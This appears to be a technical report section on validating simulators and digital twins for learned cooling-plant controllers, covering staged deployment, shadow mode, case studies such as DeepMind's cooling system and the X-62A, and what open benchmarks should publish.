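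Regulation 185 relies less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and on-road monitoring, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Monitoring can reveal errors that did not appear in simulation, but only after the vehicles are in traffic. Countries are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unsettled points.

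### When the controller learned in the simulator

These frameworks mostly assume that people design a product and then use a simulator to predict how it will behave. With a learned controller, the simulator also shapes the design. If the simulator's $h$ is too high, the policy learns to pump too slowly, and slow pumping then appears safe when tested in the same simulator. An assessor who looks only at how much of the test evidence comes from the simulator would miss its influence on the design.

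The EU regulation's question about influence on the driving system could be read as covering training, but its detailed requirements are for tools that validate the system. The manufacturer is also expected to choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform equally well outside them. This is hard to achieve when training searches for places where the simulator is wrong.

Hall and Turner give an example closer to the problem, involving human trainees. If a simulator for missile operators exaggerates the missile's range, trainees may learn to fire at targets they can't reach. If it understates the range, they may let reachable targets go. The Navy calls this negative training and considers it when setting the required accuracy. A reinforcement-learning policy can also learn the wrong behavior from a simulator's errors, including errors a human would never notice.

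V&V 40 sets the evidence required for a known context of use, but the conditions a policy will steer the system toward are not known until training ends. The operator therefore needs to assess the simulator again after training and after each retraining. The EU regulation already requires manufacturers to keep every version of a simulator that produced certification data. For a learned controller, they should also keep the version used to train it.

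### Four stages towards operation

Even a good assessment can miss an error, so developers usually give a new controller control of the plant in stages. Naug and colleagues set out four for LC-Opt:

1. Train and test policies in the simulator, and develop guardrails that block commands leading to a violation.
2. Check the twin and the controllers on a small physical cooling loop.
3. Run the controller in shadow mode in a real data centre, where it reads live sensors but its commands only go into a log.
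4. Give it supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant, then extend this.

So far they have reported only simulation results. Their plan doesn't set pass marks for moving from one stage to the next. Someone should set them before the tests begin, because a team that has spent a year on a controller will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

Guardrails from the first stage can inherit the simulator's errors. In a simulator with $h = 10$, a rule that the pump must never run below 0.50 appears to keep the machine within the 40 °C limit. On a plant where deposits have lowered $h$ to 9, that pump speed lets the machine settle at 42.2 °C. A rule that responds to the measured temperature would avoid this mistake, as long as the thermometer works and the pump can respond in time.

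**Hardware in the loop.** In the strict sense, a hardware-in-the-loop test connects real components to a simulation of everything else. For the pump, an engineer might connect the real control computer and motor to a simulated machine. This would reveal the motor's ten-second delay, lost messages and, if the controller is a language-model agent, the time it takes to choose an action. It would not reveal a wrong $h$, because the water and the machine would still be simulated.

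The cooling loop that Naug and colleagues plan would contain real water and could also test the valves, but a small loop can't show how 25 cooling distribution units affect one another when they share a supply.

Test rigs can introduce errors too. Ryan and colleagues put their self-driving golf cart on rollers and stood panels representing people and cars in front of it. The room was much shorter than a road, so they scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop. At these shorter distances, the cart's distance readings varied widely, although its sensors had been fairly accurate at the originally specified distances. Ryan and colleagues concluded that a good simulator may sometimes be the better choice.

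**Shadow mode.** Suppose controller B keeps running the pump at 0.70 on the plant with deposits, where the machine stays at 35.9 °C, while controller A runs in shadow mode. Every second, A reads 35.9 °C and proposes a speed of 0.52, but the pump stays at 0.70, so the next reading is the same. After a month the log contains 2.6 million proposals and no violations, because the logged temperatures are the plant's response to B. If the pump had followed A's proposals, the machine would have reached 41.4 °C.

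Shadow mode can also make a good controller look bad. For example, a controller might lower its pump setting by 0.01 every second while the machine is below 38 °C and raise it when the machine is hotter. If it controlled the plant, the machine would warm past 38 °C and the controller would raise the setting again. In shadow mode its setting has no effect on the temperature, so if the machine stays below 38 °C, the controller keeps lowering the setting to zero.

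In shadow mode, operators can check the commands a controller proposes but can't observe their effects, because the plant doesn't carry them out. Naug and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that shadow mode lets operators verify performance on real data without risk. Operators can see how the controller handles missing readings and unfamiliar weather, how often it disagrees with the existing controller, and whether it ever proposes something absurd. They can also run the simulator alongside the plant, feed it the commands the plant did carry out, and check its predictions over a whole season. To learn what the controller's own proposals would have done, they still have to trust the simulator or use a method such as Dejavu, which needs an existing controller that sometimes takes the same actions.

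**Limited authority.** The operator lets the new controller act within a narrow range and sees for the first time how the plant responds to it. Suppose controller A may choose any speed from 0.65 to 0.75. It chooses 0.65 to save electricity, and the machine settles at 37.1 °C instead of the 35.4 °C the simulator predicted. This reveals the error in $h$ while the machine is still almost 3 °C below its limit. With $h$ corrected to 9, the simulator predicts 41.4 °C at 0.52, the speed A would choose without the restriction, so the operator knows not to allow that speed.

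A fallback controller should take over if the temperature gets too high or the readings stop making sense. The fallback also needs testing, because it may have very little time to act. If the machine's heat jumps to 180 kW with the pump at 0.70, the temperature rises from 38 to 40 °C in about three and a half seconds. A fallback that commands full speed at 38 °C would act too late if the motor takes ten seconds to respond, so the operator would have to keep the machine cooler beforehand.

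The operator can then widen the range and add more of the plant, but should first wait for more days of operation, including some in hot weather. Starting on non-critical equipment means testing on lightly loaded cabinets, which shows little about how the policy will handle fully loaded ones.

### What deployments have shown

The DCVerse design includes most of these safeguards. Its digital twin simulates each candidate command before the plant receives it and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. An expert can then approve the command, change it or fall back on a more conservative policy.

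However, the saving of up to 4.09% mentioned earlier was measured in the calibrated twin, not on a live cooling system. Zhang and colleagues compared the policies with a rule-based strategy inside the twin, where the air entering the servers always stayed within the agreed 18 to 27 °C. A policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08%, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%.

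The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%, so the saving is only about twice the error. Some of that error probably cancels when the two strategies are compared, because it affects both. But the better policy consistently chose colder water than the rules did, and the twin may be less accurate at those temperatures if the plant's records contain few hours with water that cold. Zhang and colleagues say the method still needs broader testing in real data centres.

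Google has reported results from working cooling plants. Its AI company DeepMind first built a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and applied themselves. In 2018 the two companies announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. Its predictions came from neural networks trained on data from the plants, rather than from a physics simulator. It stayed within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. The local control system checked every command again, and operators could return to the ordinary control rules at any time.

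The energy savings grew from about 12% at the start to around 30% after nine months. DeepMind attributed this increase to the growing amount of data. That is plausible, since a controller that tries new settings produces kinds of data that years of ordinary operation do not.

AI controllers moved from simulation to a real aircraft with the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had AI programs fight simulated air battles, and the winner beat an experienced human pilot 5–0. When AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022, the team found no major problems but saw differences from the simulated results. The aircraft flew defensive manoeuvres first, then head-on passes against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over.

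Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In its announcement, DARPA did not report how many of these changes corrected errors that had not shown up in simulation. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, which is encouraging. But even if all 21 flights had needed no intervention, that would be consistent with an intervention rate of up to 13% per flight, assuming the software stayed the same throughout.

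## What an open benchmark can and cannot release

People outside a project can check its safety claims only with the material that the developers publish. The label "open source" usually refers to code, but a simulated plant has at least seven parts, and developers can publish some and withhold others:

| Part | What an outsider can check with it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper code | How the benchmark computes rewards, ends episodes and counts violations | An episode that ends at midnight could hide overheating just afterwards |
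| Model equations | Which physics the simulator includes | Nobody can see that the pump motor has no delay |
| Parameters | Whether $h$ and $C$ agree with a data sheet or a step test | A badly calibrated value looks like a measured one |
| Compiled model | The published scores, by rerunning the tests | Others may rebuild a slightly different plant |
| Validation data | The simulator's errors, including any that the developers did not report | Readers have to trust the developers' choice of error measure |
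| Workloads | Whether the tests include hot days and sudden loads | A violation rate refers to unknown conditions |
| Trained policies | How the tested controller reacts to new faults | Retraining produces a different controller |

Validation data matters most for a safety claim, and it is often the hardest to get. McKerracher, Mukherjee and colleagues write in *Fresco* that the shortage of public operating data from supercomputers holds back research on their dependability.

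### What LC-Opt and ExaDigiT have published

Much of LC-Opt is open. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues still kept their library of cooling components in an internal repository at Oak Ridge, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Advanced AutoCSM Usage for Model Building* now lists download addresses for that library and the three other packages needed to build a plant model. One of those three is *AutoCSM*, a program that turns a text file into a model, which Greenwood, Kumar and Brewer (2024) released under two permissive licences.

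Access to the source matters because a paper rarely describes a model completely. Naug and colleagues write that the polynomial they apply to each blade group's heat usually has a linear coefficient of 1 and a quadratic coefficient of 0.015, but they don't give the unit. If the heat is in kilowatts, 40 kW becomes 64 kW. If it is in watts, 40 kW becomes 24 megawatts, which is more than Frontier draws on an average day. Kilowatts seem likely, but someone with the source could check the unit and see which plants use other values.

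The text file that describes a plant can be just as important. To save computing time, Greenwood and colleagues added an option to AutoCSM that replaces a group of identical units with one representative unit. With this option on, ten cabinets become one, and the simulation can't show a single cabinet overheating while the other nine stay cool. A reader needs the text file to know whether the option was on.

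It is less clear whether an outsider can rebuild a plant with free software. ExaDigiT's *CoolingModel* documentation lists Dymola, a commercial program for building and exporting Modelica models, as a prerequisite. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's guide allows either Dymola or OpenModelica, which is free. AutoCSM's design does not depend on a particular tool, but Greenwood and colleagues demonstrated it with Dymola, and in 2024 Kumar and colleagues described support for OpenModelica as future work. Exporting the same plant with both programs and comparing the results would settle the question and also test the model's numerical accuracy.

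People can still run the compiled units without Dymola. In *Foundations for FMU Surrogate Model Design in ExaDigiT*, Nigatu, Brewer and colleagues analyse simulations from the compiled cooling models of three supercomputers, as a first step towards faster approximations. But a compiled unit is hard to review. In a change to ExaDigiT's code titled *Use git submodules with POWER9CSM*, Brewer reduced the number of cooling units in the description of the Italian supercomputer Marconi100 from 51 to 49. Anyone can read the change and see that the old file had marked two racks as missing, so the new one probably describes the same machine more neatly. When the compiled model of Marconi100 changed, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's code site showed only that the file had shrunk by 136 KiB, which could mean that someone had removed two unused racks or altered every heat exchanger.

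### Could an outsider repeat the validation?

LC-Opt's installation guide links to a public file with the heat and weather for 7 April 2024, the day of the Frontier validation. An outsider can use it to simulate that day again, but also needs the plant's measured response to compare the simulation with the plant. Brewer and colleagues list the measurements they used: temperatures, flows and pump speeds for each cooling distribution unit every 15 seconds, and pressures, temperatures and pump power for the central plant at intervals of up to ten minutes. Without these measurements, an outsider cannot recompute the simulation's errors or investigate why the simulated coolant temperature fluctuated too much. Even the full set would not reveal a short peak in the central pumps' power, because the plant recorded their power only every ten minutes.

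Other Oak Ridge records are public, including the waste heat data that Sun (2024) published in *Frontier HPC & Facility Data* for research into reusing that heat. For independent validation, Marconi100 looks more promising than Frontier. *M100 ExaData* describes a public dataset of 49.9 terabytes that covers the machine's workload, facility and infrastructure over two and a half years. The starting example in ExaDigiT's *Resource Allocator and Power Simulator (RAPS)* documentation already uses public job records from Marconi100, and Brewer's instructions explain how to add its cooling model. An outsider could compare that model with data from more than one summer, provided that the dataset includes the flows and temperatures the model predicts. The comparison would test how ExaDigiT builds such models, although it would not validate the Frontier model.

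Repeating LC-Opt's scores is a separate problem. Naug and colleagues publish their training settings, so others can train a policy for the same two million steps. It would be a new controller, and its score might differ from the published 95.63% because of the training, the compiled plant or the test conditions. To separate these causes, an outsider needs the original policy and the heat and weather records used to test it.

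### Reasons for withholding

Some of the information belongs to equipment makers. Kumar and colleagues found public performance curves for Frontier's pumps but got the heat-exchanger data from the manufacturer. Brewer and colleagues had to contact several organisations for technical data, and each might have to agree before anyone publishes it. Greenwood and colleagues expect some users to write proprietary extensions to AutoCSM and keep them private.

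Security is a better reason to withhold some parts of a benchmark than others. Brewer and colleagues list studying the effects of cyberattacks on a cooling plant as a possible use of their twin, and an attacker could use an accurate model for the same purpose. From the pump model, for instance, an attacker could learn that cutting the power for about five seconds is enough to push controller B's machine over 40 °C. An attacker would learn much less from the wrapper code or a table of validation errors, so security is a weak reason to withhold those.

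The power module's workload inputs include each job's name, start time and power use, which could reveal who was working on what. A cooling model needs only the total heat at each cooling unit, so developers can publish those totals without the job records.

Licences are often the most stubborn obstacle, because the people who built the model may have no right to share what went into it.

### Electric grids and other stand-in plants

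Power grids have all of these problems. In the United States, detailed network models can count as critical infrastructure information, and researchers may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see them. Many therefore work with synthetic grids. A well-known example from Texas A&M University has 2,000 nodes spread across the map of Texas. Its designers built it from public data on population and power stations and matched the statistics of real networks, but its power lines do not follow the real ones.

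Even engineers with access to the real network may not be able to inspect every part of it. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers often supply simulation models of them as compiled programs to protect their control software. An engineer can simulate a dip in voltage and watch the response but can't read the rules that produce it. Suppose an inverter shuts down after three dips within ten seconds. An engineer who tests only single dips, whatever their depth and length, will never trigger the shutdown, and may approve a grid controller that fails when a thunderstorm causes several dips in quick succession.

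Such details have mattered in practice. During a California wildfire in 2016, short circuits on transmission lines caused the grid to lose about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that many of the inverters had misread the brief distortion as a drop in the grid's frequency and disconnected. A simulator whose inverters measure frequency perfectly would not have shown this, even if its map of the lines were accurate.

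A synthetic plant can still support some claims about safety. It is good enough for debugging. If controller B is safer than controller A on fifty varied synthetic grids, that is some evidence that B is also safer on a real grid within the same range. A synthetic plant can also reveal ways a controller might fail. If a controller on a synthetic grid opens one line and overloads the next, the operator of a real grid can look for the same sequence in the private model. A synthetic plant can't provide a real violation rate, because nobody knows how often its conditions occur in any real plant. A proof can carry over to a real grid if it depends on a few stated limits, such as a maximum load, because the operator can check those limits without publishing the network.

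A generic reactor model can also be atypical. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) presents a virtual nuclear plant for testing robots, learning systems and defences against cyberattacks, built around a simulator of a generic pressurised-water reactor. In this simulator, two pumps return water from each steam generator to the reactor, whereas most designs have one, according to the paper. A controller that copes with a failed pump in the simulator may be relying on the second pump. Using a generic model does have an advantage for security research, because the team can publish an attack on it without giving anyone a plan for attacking a particular power station.

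### Arguments for and against openness

Openness makes errors easier to find. Naug and colleagues report that one of their decision trees has 830 nodes and 1,659 leaves, which is impossible because every leaf is also a node. A tree that splits in two at each branch and has 830 leaves has exactly 1,659 nodes, so they must have swapped the numbers. Readers could find this mistake only because the paper gives this much detail. The mistake is harmless, but swapping a pair of valve limits would be serious.

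A shared model also gives research groups a common baseline. ExaDigiT's community had 93 members when Brewer and colleagues described it in 2024. *Trace Replay Simulation of MIT SuperCloud for Studying Optimal Sustainability Policies* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the community had more than 150 members, from ten supercomputing centres and several companies. By then its digital twins included one of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

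The main argument against publishing everything is that developers will tune their controllers to the public test, even without meaning to. Suppose the pump benchmark publishes one day of data, in which the heat jumps to 180 kW at two in the afternoon. A policy that takes the time of day as an input will learn to cool the machine just before two. It will pass the test every time but fail on a plant where the jump comes at eleven. Naug and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by testing on records the policies had not been trained on. Once such records are public, other developers can train on them, and they may also end up in language models' training data.

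A public model also goes out of date. Kumar and colleagues note that Frontier's plant has room to grow from five to ten cooling towers and from four to eight intermediate pumps. If Oak Ridge adds a tower, or deposits narrow the pipes, people can keep publishing better scores on a model that no longer matches the plant.

### Between open and closed

Scoring controllers on hidden plant variants is an easy way to counter tuning to the published plants. The organisers publish twenty plants for training and keep twenty more for scoring, with different pipes, loads and faults. AutoCSM suits this well because a new plant needs only a new text file. But hidden variants can't reveal physics that all forty plants leave out, so the simulator still needs to be validated.

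In a hosted evaluation, developers submit a controller, and the plant's owner runs it on a private model and returns only the score. The results can still reveal the model's parameters. If a developer's policy holds the pump at 0.50 and the developer learns that the machine settled at 42.2 °C, the pump equation gives $h = 100/(0.50 \times 22.2)$, or about 9. If the host returns only "pass" or "fail", the developer can try a slightly different speed each time, halving the possible range, and find $h$ to within 0.01 after ten answers. A real plant has many more parameters, but the host should still limit the number of submissions, which also limits tuning.

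Owners who can't share raw data can publish statistics about the simulator's errors. For a temperature limit, they should publish the errors in peak temperature and in time above the limit, separately for hot and cool days and for each range of pump speeds. JGCRI's *Inputs for Modeling Supply*, the documentation of a global energy and climate model, describes a similar compromise. The model's historical energy data is proprietary, but its developers release the processing code and aggregated results, so anyone who buys the original data can repeat the work.

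An independent auditor can examine the private data under a confidentiality agreement, rerun the comparison and publish the result. The auditor should choose the error measures before seeing how the simulator performs. Readers still have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting a developer who wants the simulator to pass.

All of these arrangements depend on knowing which version someone tested. Sun's dataset went through three versions on 19 July 2024 alone, so a citation of "the July 2024 data" could refer to any of them. LC-Opt helps by putting the number of cabinets and what appears to be a date in the name of a compiled plant, but the compiled Marconi100 model kept its name when its contents changed. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would identify the exact file because changing even one number in the file changes the code.

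The easiest way to improve LC-Opt would be to publish the plant's measured temperatures and flows for 7 April 2024 alongside the heat and weather inputs. This would let anyone check the validation, and it would probably give away little because the inputs are already public.

### What to publish before others rely on it

Before anyone cites a benchmark as evidence for a safety claim, its release should contain:

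1. The exact claim and context of use, and the conditions that they exclude.
2. The wrapper code and model equations, with build instructions that someone outside the team has followed successfully. For a sealed component, the release should list the tests that its model has passed against the real device.
3. Every parameter, marked as measured, taken from a data sheet, calibrated or invented.
4. The compiled model, its hash and the version of the source that produced it.
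5. The validation inputs and the plant's measured responses, with the accuracy of the sensors. If these must stay private, an auditor's report should give the errors in the quantities that the claim depends on.
6. The validation domain as a file that software can read, so that the benchmark can warn users when a controller leaves it.
7. The heat, weather and faults used for training and for testing, or a description of any that the organisers keep hidden.
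8. The tested controller, with logs of every run. For a language-model agent, this means the model version, the prompt and the tools.
9. A list of known errors, a history of changes and the date when someone last compared the model with the plant.
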